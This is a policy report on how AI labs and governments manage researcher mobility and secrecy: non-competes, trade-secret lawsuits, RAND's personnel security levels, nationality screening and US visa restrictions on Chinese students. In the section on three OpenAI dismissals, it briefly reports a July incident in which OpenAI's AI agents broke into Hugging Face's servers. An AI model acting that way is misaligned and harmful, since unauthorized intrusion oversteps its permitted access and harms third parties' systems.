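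| | California | UK | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-competes | Void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | Valid if no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest | Valid for up to two years, for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of secrecy |
| Pay while waiting | Not applicable | Normal pay during garden leave; the law requires none during a non-compete | Monthly compensation, by default 30% of average former pay |
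| Status in 2026 | Ban in force; since 2024 it also covers contracts signed elsewhere | A government consultation on limits or a ban closed in February; no new limit seems to be in force | In force, with tighter court rules and official guidance since September 2025 |

The US has no federal ban on noncompete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in 2024, but a Texas court struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. California's ban has an exception for selling a business, so a noncompete can bind founders in an ordinary acquisition. The exception may not apply to a license-and-hire deal, in which the founders don't sell their company.

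Chinese technology companies have used non-competes widely, sometimes for fairly junior staff. Chinese media have reported that former employees of PDD, which owns the shopping app Temu, were followed and filmed entering their new offices so that the company could prove a breach. Rules that took effect in September 2025 discourage such wide use. The Supreme People's Court said that a non-compete doesn't bind someone who had no access to confidential information, and labor ministry guidance recommends compensation of at least half of former pay if the restriction lasts more than a year.

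Non-compete clauses may still cover senior model researchers, yet roughly 30 specialists reportedly moved from ByteDance to Tencent within a year. ByteDance may have chosen not to enforce its clauses, or some of the specialists may have waited out their restrictions, but the clauses didn't prevent the moves.

Paid leave fails when people wait it out and join competitors as soon as it ends. DeepMind has still lost staff to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so its terms have at best slowed people down. Long restrictions can also put off recruits. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week about escaping their notice periods and non-competes. A non-compete fails if the employee hides the new job, for example by being paid through another company, or moves somewhere that won't enforce it. An American employer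 would struggle to enforce one against someone already working in Beijing.

### What non-competes do to mobility and innovation

The best-known study, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009), used patents to track how often inventors changed employers before and after Michigan lifted its ban on non-competes. The legislature repealed the long-standing ban in 1985 as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to other states that continued not to enforce non-competes. It fell most among inventors whose skills suited one firm or who worked in a narrow technical field.

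Nobody seems to have planned the change, so the legislature was probably not responding to a trend in inventors' careers. The main worry is that the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy, was changing at the same time, but Marx and colleagues accounted for this. Patent records also miss moves by people who didn't patent both before and after moving. Still, a later change in the opposite direction gave a similar result. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, found that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, their mobility rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

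If frontier AI researchers are like Michigan's specialized inventors, non-competes would make them change employers somewhat less often, but most who want to leave would still go. The firms trying to hire AI researchers also offer far more money than most inventors are ever offered.

People who favor free movement often point to Silicon Valley. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes let engineers spread ideas between firms, while ideas stayed inside companies around Boston, where courts enforced such clauses. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed employers unusually often both there and elsewhere in California, but workers in other industries did not. The ban covers every industry and dates from 1872, so it can't explain Silicon Valley's success by itself. Stanford University,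 military contracts and venture capital also mattered.

The opposing argument is that a firm will spend less on know-how if its staff can take it to a competitor. Some evidence supports this. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, found that workers received 14% more training in states with average enforcement of non-competes than in states with none. Jeffers (2024) found that stricter enforcement led established, knowledge-intensive firms to invest more, but that fewer new firms entered the same industries.

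Enforceable noncompetes seem to reduce innovation overall. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied many changes in state law and found that an average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Patents are a poor measure of progress at AI labs, which keep many methods secret. But the labs' behavior is consistent with this finding, since they have spent enormous sums in a state where any researcher can leave for a competitor. Most of that money goes into computing power, which stays when people leave, and a lab can benefit from a new method within months.

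Free movement is therefore probably good for AI progress in California as a whole, even when it hurts the lab that loses a researcher. A government trying to slow the spread of know-how would consider the same effect harmful, although most of these moves are between American companies.

### Suing after the person has gone

xAI's case against Li mostly concerned files. It alleges that he uploaded confidential material to personal storage, renamed files and deleted logs to hide this, and later admitted it in writing with his lawyer present. On September 2, 2025, the judge, Rita Lin, signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It barred Li from generative-AI work at any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. So the work ban depended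 on his devices, although the order also told him not to use xAI's confidential information in any form. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. There was also a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). No final judgment against Li seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

xAI sued OpenAI separately on September 24, 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left that summer, nearly all for OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes how varied the claims were. xAI accused a second engineer of copying files, including a recording of a meeting with Elon Musk, but did not say that two of the others had taken anything at all. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and not what OpenAI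 did.

The original complaint covered confidential information more broadly, including source code. In the revised one, xAI focused more on the knowledge in Li's head and treated OpenAI's questions about his past work as attempts to obtain its secrets. On June 15 Lin dismissed the suit for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that ruling otherwise could make employers liable whenever they asked.

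xAI had two further problems. Its early win against Li meant that he never worked at OpenAI, which made it hard to argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which some other states accept. Under that doctrine, a court can act because someone's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use its secrets. California courts regard this as a non-compete by another name, as Beck Reed Riden explains.

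A company without inside evidence can argue that a competitor moved too fast to have done the work itself. That argument succeeded at an early stage of *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars. A startup showed advanced driving features ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The argument is weaker for AI models, because skilled people can also build them very quickly with public methods, as Mistral's founders did.

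The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, was also about files. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was in talks with one Chinese startup and founding another. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding told investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer argued that he "never used" the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

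In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

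The theft convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. On September 1 Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

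Ding had worked at Google for three years when he began copying, yet he still wanted the documents. That supports the view that one person can't remember the details of a large computing system. But these cases can't show how much know-how people take with them in their heads, because remembering, unlike copying files, leaves no records that a company can take to court.

Lawsuits are also slow. xAI's suit against OpenAI lasted almost nine months without getting far enough for xAI to demand internal records. By then, much of what a recruit knew on leaving would be out of date. A lawsuit is probably failing if the plaintiff can list departures and messages but can't name anything in the competitor's model that came from the stolen material. Fear of being sued may still help, since OpenAI dropped Li within weeks, but it gives a competitor more reason to reject recruits who bring files than those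 who bring only what they remember.

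## Vetting staff and dividing access to secrets inside a lab

Courts can do little about what former employees remember, so a lab has to decide beforehand how much each employee gets to know. Ideas are harder to protect than a model's parameters. The parameters are an enormous file that a lab can keep on a few servers and off laptops, and software can detect a transfer that large. An employee can pass on an idea in a conversation that no log records, and the lab can't take it back from someone who has learned it. Personnel security is the vetting, access rules and monitoring meant to stop staff from passing on secrets, knowingly or not. For ideas, it depends mostly on limiting how many people know each one.

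### Where experts expect leaks

The most detailed public guide is the RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. RAND consulted 20 experts, half at a two-day meeting and half through worksheets, and held longer interviews with eight experts. The experts judged which ways of obtaining a secret were feasible for five classes of adversary. These range from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

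RAND lists 44 routes by which a lab's secrets can get out, from software flaws to armed break-ins. It took 38 from its earlier study on protecting model parameters. Five of the six new routes involve people who talk, leave the company or work where others can see or hear them.

Human sources worried the experts most. These include employees who take bribes or give in to threats, and people who unknowingly say too much at a conference. The experts rated former employees as a feasible source even for the weakest adversary, because this route depends on the lab's lapses and needs no technical skill.

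All this is expert opinion and isn't based on a count of real leaks. Only one of the 20 experts specialized in AI research, and RAND doesn't publish the scores for each route. The ranking is still consistent with Collins's finding that laboratories learned to build lasers through visits, calls and new staff.

### A personnel security program, step by step

A lab starts by classifying what it knows. RAND recommends a few formal labels based on how much damage disclosure would do. Each label determines where staff may store a document and who may open it. An insight that rivals will find within weeks isn't worth much inconvenience to protect. The labels should also cover failed experiments, which are easy to overlook because nobody uses them.

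Next, the lab limits who knows each secret. The usual method is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what the job requires. RAND illustrates it with an invented data researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. What happens depends on which of RAND's five security levels her lab has reached:

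- **Level 1:** Chen opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could.
- **Level 2:** Her manager asks the training team, which sends a summary.
- **Level 3:** The recipe belongs to a compartment with a code name and a list of approved people. One of them writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert, because these two groups have never exchanged anything before.
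- **Level 4:** Two approved people must agree to the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a mark that identifies it as hers. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who breaks into her team's systems learns nothing more about the recipe.
- **Level 5:** Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people supervise its delivery on a storage device.

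Chen always gets an answer, but it might take minutes at level 1 and weeks at level 5. From level 2 up, she also loses the chance to notice something in the recipe that nobody thought to mention.

At security level 3, RAND recommends background checks for staff in sensitive roles, through commercial or government services. These checks can reveal a false résumé or an undisclosed employer, but they can't predict who will accept a better offer in two years. A state that plants an applicant will also choose someone with a clean record. RAND accepts that planted applicants are hard to detect and relies on restricting each person's access to information to limit what they can learn.

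Security training is inexpensive and addresses accidental leaks. AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret, so the training works only if secret information is clearly labeled.

The lab then monitors how people use its systems. Software learns each employee's normal pattern of use and flags unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in the number of files someone opens. This would help catch the kind of bulk copying seen in trade-secret cases, but it can't detect someone memorizing a document they are allowed to read.

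When someone leaves, the lab cancels their access, collects their devices and reminds them of their obligations. These steps don't affect what they remember, though garden leave can make that knowledge less current by the time they start their next job.

### What each level costs

RAND designed each level to stop the adversary class with the same number. It describes the costs only in words.

| Level | Adversary | What it adds for staff | Cost to speed and collaboration |
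| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Low |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks, monitoring of behavior, spot checks, a confidentiality agreement for each compartment, no personal devices for research | Noticeable, but familiar in defense contracting |
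| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Travel approval, disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to pressure, review of publications and social media, searches on leaving secure rooms, remote work only from approved sites | Changes how the whole organization works |
| 5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, no access to two top compartments at once, travel bans for some, possibly housing on site | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

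The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth the trouble. Even then, they seldom disputed the threat or the expense of strong security.

A rough calculation suggests why a company might stop at level 3. If level 4 slowed its research by 20%, the company would lose about 2.4 months of progress a year, nearly as much as the 2.5-month lead that Shlegeris guessed inside knowledge provides. A government might still want level 4 because it cares more about the lead over another country than about which American company is ahead.

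### A lab of 1,000 moves from level 2 to level 4

Consider an invented lab with 1,000 technical staff and one particularly valuable secret, its full pretraining recipe. The numbers below are assumptions, not measurements.

| Group | Staff | Know the recipe at level 2 | Know it at level 4 | What most of the group loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 200 | 200 | 45 | Every part of the recipe except their own |
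| Post-training | 250 | 80 | 5 | The settings and data behind the model they receive |
| Data | 150 | 60 | 5 | Everything except summaries like Chen's |
| Infrastructure | 250 | 40 | 3 | The purpose of the jobs they keep running |
| Evaluation and safety | 150 | 20 | 2 | The training history that might explain a model's behavior |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 60 | |

If 10% of staff leave each year, about 40 of the leavers know the recipe at level 2 and 6 at level 4. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of passing it to a rival, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87% at level 2 (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) and 26% at level 4 (1 − 0.95⁶). Level 4 is a large improvement, but one leak is enough, so the lab should still expect to lose the recipe every few years, though it may be out of date by then.

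Restricting access hurts collaboration more than the headcount suggests. Cutting the number of people who can discuss the recipe from 400 to 60 reduces the number of possible pairs from 79,800 to 1,770, a loss of 98%. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but one might have been between a post-training researcher with a puzzling result and the pretraining engineer who could have explained it.

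The lab can do most of this itself, including drawing up compartments, separating the encryption keys, requiring two people to approve access and setting travel rules. It would probably need government help to vet people against intelligence records and to learn which trips and contacts are risky. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say levels 4 and 5 require government-standard vetting, although their detailed list includes cleared staff only at level 5. They advise labs that may need these levels to start early on secure buildings and vetting, because both take a long time.

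A researcher who resigns from the level 4 lab leaves with their general skill, the secrets of their own compartment, and knowledge of what failed there and which colleagues are worth hiring. The 60 people who know the whole recipe are the most valuable to rivals, and they are also the senior staff rivals are most likely to approach.

Strict rules could encourage researchers to leave for employers that won't search their bags or read their social media posts. If turnover at the level 4 lab rose from 10% to 15%, nine people a year would leave with the recipe instead of six. That is still far fewer than 40, but the lab would also lose 50 more skilled people a year.

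### Should a lab screen by nationality?

RAND's security levels mention nationality only at level 5, where a lab would limit its most sensitive insights to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons. The lower levels base their rules on role and access.

Some people want labs to look harder at Chinese staff well before that point. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned in 2025 that Beijing can put pressure on Chinese nationals at American labs through their relatives at home. The threat is plausible, because a 2017 law requires Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work and Beijing has reportedly begun to restrict travel by the families of some AI executives. An employee under this kind of pressure may be loyal to their employer and still feel unable to refuse.

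Opponents reply that American labs depend on these researchers. Matt Sheehan, who led the Carnegie follow-up, has argued that the American AI industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent. Labs can also lose people by appearing to distrust them. Yao Shunyu, the researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave.

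Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also argue that origin predicts little about who will leak. Two of the best-known spies they mention, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were American citizens with security clearances. Montes acted out of political conviction and Hanssen for money. Suspicion based on ancestry also produces mistakes. The law professor Andrew Kim found in 2018 that as many as one in five people of Asian descent charged under US economic espionage law may have been innocent, about twice the rate for other defendants.

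These cases show that citizenship doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, but they don't show that all staff pose an equal risk. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 staff have close family in China and that pressure from the state gives each a 0.5% chance of passing on a secret in a given year, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. The 300 would then account for 1.5 of the 2.2 leaks expected each year. Excluding them would cut expected leaks by about two-thirds, but the lab would lose 30% of its staff, nearly all of whom would never have leaked anything. If everyone were equally likely to leak, excluding the same people would cut expected leaks by only 30%. Nobody seems to have published data that show how large the difference is.

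A lab can address the pressure more directly by asking everyone who knows its most valuable secrets whether a foreign government could threaten someone close to them. This is similar to RAND's level 4 rule on reporting relationships. It would cover an American whose husband's parents live in Shanghai, but not a Chinese-born engineer with no family in China. Chinese staff would still face more of these questions than others. The rule works only if people who report a threat get help, since people won't report one if they would lose their job for it.

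US law makes broad screening risky for employers. Civil-rights law forbids them to reject people because of national origin, except in jobs covered by a government security program. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export, but unpublished methods for training language models don't seem to be on the control list.

Government facilities have gone further. Since April 2025, a defense law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of US nuclear weapons laboratories, with some exceptions. In September 2025, NASA barred Chinese nationals with US visas from its buildings and networks. No similar rule seems to be in force for private AI labs.

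### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about sensitive information also affect what staff may tell outsiders the lab has invited in. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent evaluator, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

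OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not disclose them or link the dismissals to METR. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

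The three give different reasons for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." Wang, a program manager, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter published on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to limit what outside evaluators can see.

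The public evidence can't settle who is right, since OpenAI has released no details and the three are describing their own conduct. Some of RAND's measures might have prevented the dispute, though. At level 3, special access expires automatically, so Wang would not have needed anyone to remove hers. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. This resembles the summaries Chen receives, but in RAND's example the owner of the secret also approves the transfer. A written approval for each disclosure to METR would have shown whether Korbak had exceeded his authority.

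OpenAI also weakens its own rules by not disclosing the details, because staff can't tell from the case what they must avoid and their safest response is to tell evaluators less. RAND recommends introducing whistleblower protection at level 2, before most of the monitoring that might discourage people from reporting a problem.

### Does the White House accord cover vetting?

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord on "super intelligence", its name for AI, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House is considering whether to make them binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The vice president praised the administration's preference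 for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Nothing made public by early December seems to commit the companies to vetting their staff. "Internal controls" could include background checks and limits on access, or could refer only to how companies test and release models.

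Companies may end up writing the standards themselves. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow them to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton's office also sets government policy on security clearances, so it could help with the vetting that labs can't do alone. But an industry body would have little reason to ask for that help, because strict vetting would slow hiring for every member.

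## Restricting visas for Chinese students and researchers: the rules and their measured effect

The US government decides which foreign researchers are able to join a lab, and the lab can vet only those people. Most arrive on student visas and later need further permission to stay and work, and the government can refuse them at each step.

### From student visa to permanent residence

Lin, an invented student, has a computer science degree from a university in Beijing and a place on a doctoral program in California. She applies for an F-1 student visa at a US consulate. Once admitted to the United States, she can stay as long as she is enrolled and keeps to the visa's conditions. Visiting researchers usually need a J-1 exchange visa instead.

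After finishing a degree, a foreign student can work in her field through Optional Practical Training (OPT). Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) gives the current limit as 12 months, plus 24 more for degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

During that time an employer can sponsor her for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, and Congress caps new ones at 65,000 a year, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). People with US graduate degrees compete for another 20,000. Demand exceeds the cap, so a lottery decides who can apply. A researcher with well-cited papers may prefer the O-1, an uncapped visa for people of "extraordinary ability".

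The last step is permanent residence, the "green card". Limits on the number from each country make Chinese-born applicants wait, often for years.

| Step | Restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student or exchange visa | Proclamation 10043, which bars graduate students and researchers with ties to certain Chinese institutions | In force since June 2020 |
| Student or exchange visa | Closer checks on Chinese applicants, including their social media | In force since 2025 |
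| Doctorate | Four-year limit on each stay | Struck down on November 16 |
| OPT | Fees of $70,000 for the first period and $30,000 for an extension | Proposed |
| H-1B visa | $100,000 payment for people hired from abroad | Blocked in court |
| O-1 visa | No comparable new fee | Not applicable |
| Permanent residence | Country limits | In force for decades |

So the new federal restrictions actually in force act mainly at the consulate, before Lin has learned anything in the US.

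### Proclamation 10043

President Trump signed the proclamation in May 2020, and President Biden left it in place. In the text, published in the Federal Register as *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020), Trump accused China of a campaign to acquire sensitive US technology, partly to modernize its military. The White House said in a fact sheet at the time that the aim was to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology.

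The rule bars Chinese nationals seeking an F or J visa for graduate study or research if they receive funding from an institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, or have ever studied, worked or done research at such an institution. The law firm Constangy quotes the definition of that strategy as actions by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technologies and use them to advance its military capabilities. Undergraduates are exempt, as are people in fields that officials judge would not help the strategy, but AI is unlikely to be one of those fields.

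The government has never published a list of the institutions, so applicants have to infer it from refusals. *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article in the Chinese science magazine 知识分子, reports visa refusals for students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. If Lin took her first degree at one of these, she probably won't get to California, whatever she worked on at the university. The rule wouldn't apply to her if she planned to take secrets home but had studied at a university that officials don't connect with the military.

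The proclamation also applies only to F and J visas, so it doesn't stop a Beihang graduate from coming on an H-1B or O-1 to work at an AI company. For someone worried about frontier training know-how, the company route should matter more, because university laboratories, unlike AI companies, publish most of what they learn.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Refusals seem to have been lower at first. The State Department counted 1,964 in fiscal 2021, but that figure excludes people who didn't apply because of the proclamation. As the law firm BAL notes, the proclamation also directed the department to consider revoking the visas of people already in the US, and by September 2020 it had revoked more than 1,000.

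### The 2025 revocations

In spring 2025 immigration officials checked the names of foreign students of all nationalities already in the country against a criminal-records database. They terminated the official records of more than 4,700 students, in some cases over a traffic offense or a dismissed charge. Without an active record, a student can lose the right to stay and work. Students sued across the country, and many judges sided with them. On April 25 the government told the courts it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy.

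A month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", which he didn't define. The administration softened the policy within two weeks. After trade talks with China in June, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled.

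The reversal was partial. That August, the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas during the year, but it gave no figure for Chinese students. It had also paused new visa interviews for about three weeks in May and June. When interviews resumed, applicants had to make their social media public. 知识分子 reports that Chinese applicants in critical fields still face extra scrutiny.

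The effect of an announcement like Rubio's is hard to measure. Few Chinese students may have lost a visa because of it, but a student choosing between California and Singapore in June 2025 couldn't have known that few would.

### Time limits and fees

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to end the system that lets foreign students stay until they finish their studies. Xinhua's *Trump administration to limit international students' stay to 4 years* (2026) quotes DHS's plan to admit students for the length of their program, up to four years. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so nearly every foreign doctoral student would have needed an extension. Rahman (2026) reports in *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* that the rule would also have limited changes of program.

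Judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the rule the day before it was due to start in September and struck it down on November 16. He found that DHS had not explained how an "unreviewable, completely discretionary renewal system" would help it catch fraud (Connolly and Rose, 2026, *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*).

The proclamation in the Federal Register's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) created the $100,000 H-1B payment. The payment applies to petitions filed after September 21, 2025, according to the State Department's document of the same title, and only for people who would collect the visa abroad, according to the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that people already in the US on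 student visas are exempt. The payment would therefore not affect Lin after her doctorate, but it would affect a researcher whom a lab hires directly from Beijing or London.

Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. One in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025, finding that Congress had given the president broad power over entry to the country (the National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026)). In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax, according to the legal news service Mondaq. On July 24 an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee while the government appeals, according to CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel officers. In September Trump extended the requirement to September 21, 2027 (The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*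 (2026)), but the government still doesn't seem able to collect the fee.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposes fees that would cost a university $100,000 for each STEM graduate who works the full three years of OPT. DHS wants to reduce fraud and protect American workers. *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors skilled immigration, argues that DHS could instead bar suspicious employers from the program. It reports that 67% of foreign students who earn doctorates use OPT, and estimates that the fees would cut participation by 23% to 99%, a range too wide to show much beyond the direction of the effect.

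Neither fee applies only to Chinese nationals, who made up nearly a quarter of people on STEM OPT in 2023 and 12% of approved H-1B workers in fiscal year 2023, according to Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. Fees also do little to keep out the people frontier labs most want. Another $100,000 would hardly matter to a lab that offers a researcher millions of dollars, although it would to a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher.

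### States and universities

Some states have added their own limits. A 2023 Florida law restricts agreements between public universities and people from seven "countries of concern", including China, and universities have read it as covering paid positions for graduate students. Most doctoral students in science rely on the pay from these positions, so for them the law works much like a ban on admission. Two Chinese students and a professor sued, and in 2025 a federal judge provisionally blocked that use of the law. In January 2026 the governor of Texas froze new H-1B petitions by public universities until the end of May 2027, for applicants of any nationality.

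Universities can also restrict admissions without announcing a policy. In March 2025 a House of Representatives committee asked six of them, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, for details about their Chinese students. That December, students and faculty at Purdue, another of the six, alleged that the university had told departments to turn down Chinese applicants for graduate study. These limits don't appear in visa statistics, because rejected applicants never apply for a visa.

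### The China Initiative in court

Many researchers treat the China Initiative as part of the same policy as the visa restrictions, although it was a Justice Department program. The department began it in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. The department soon also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or jobs from their universities and US grant agencies.

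The department never published a full list of cases, so the journalists Guo, Aloe and Hao compiled a list of 77 for MIT Technology Review in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, a low rate partly because some cases were still open and others were against people in China whom US courts couldn't reach.

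Prosecutors won some serious cases. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. The academic cases went much worse:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was acquitted in September 2021 after a first jury couldn't agree.
- Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2022.
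- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.
- A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offenses. He received six months of home confinement.

None of these four was charged with stealing secrets. The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but said the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

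*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports the best-known measure of that perception, a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Kim summarizes the results in *Coming Home*, a blog post from a US research institute: 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had considered leaving the US, and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

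The survey ran in the winter of 2021–22, while the Hu and Chen cases were in the news. An association of Asian American scholars distributed it, and people who were worried had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower. People who consider moving also may not move. The answer about grants is harder to dismiss because it describes what people were doing, and a university scientist who gives up federal money usually gives up research too.

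### Fewer students, and a lower stay rate

Chinese enrollment has fallen substantially. The figures come from Open Doors, the Institute of International Education's annual count of foreign students, as reported by 知识分子 and by 谷雨星球, a Chinese education-data publication, in *中国赴美留学少了一半* (2026). The total also includes people on Optional Practical Training (OPT) and non-degree students.

| Chinese students in the US | 2019–20 | 2025–26 | Change |
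| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates | 148,000 | 75,000 | −50% |
| Graduate students | 137,000 | 114,000 | −17% |
| Total | 373,000 | 254,000 | −32% |

In 2025–26, 23.3% of these students, or about 59,000 people, were in mathematics or computer science. Most of the students who become AI researchers would come from this group, though few people in it will ever train a large model.

Visa data show a smaller decline over a shorter period. The State Department issued about 106,000 F-1 visas to Chinese nationals in fiscal 2019 and about 86,000 in fiscal 2023. However, changes in these counts don't always track changes in enrollment. In late 2014 the US began giving Chinese students five-year visas instead of one-year visas, which meant far fewer renewals. Issuance fell by more than half between 2015 and 2017 while enrollment was still growing.

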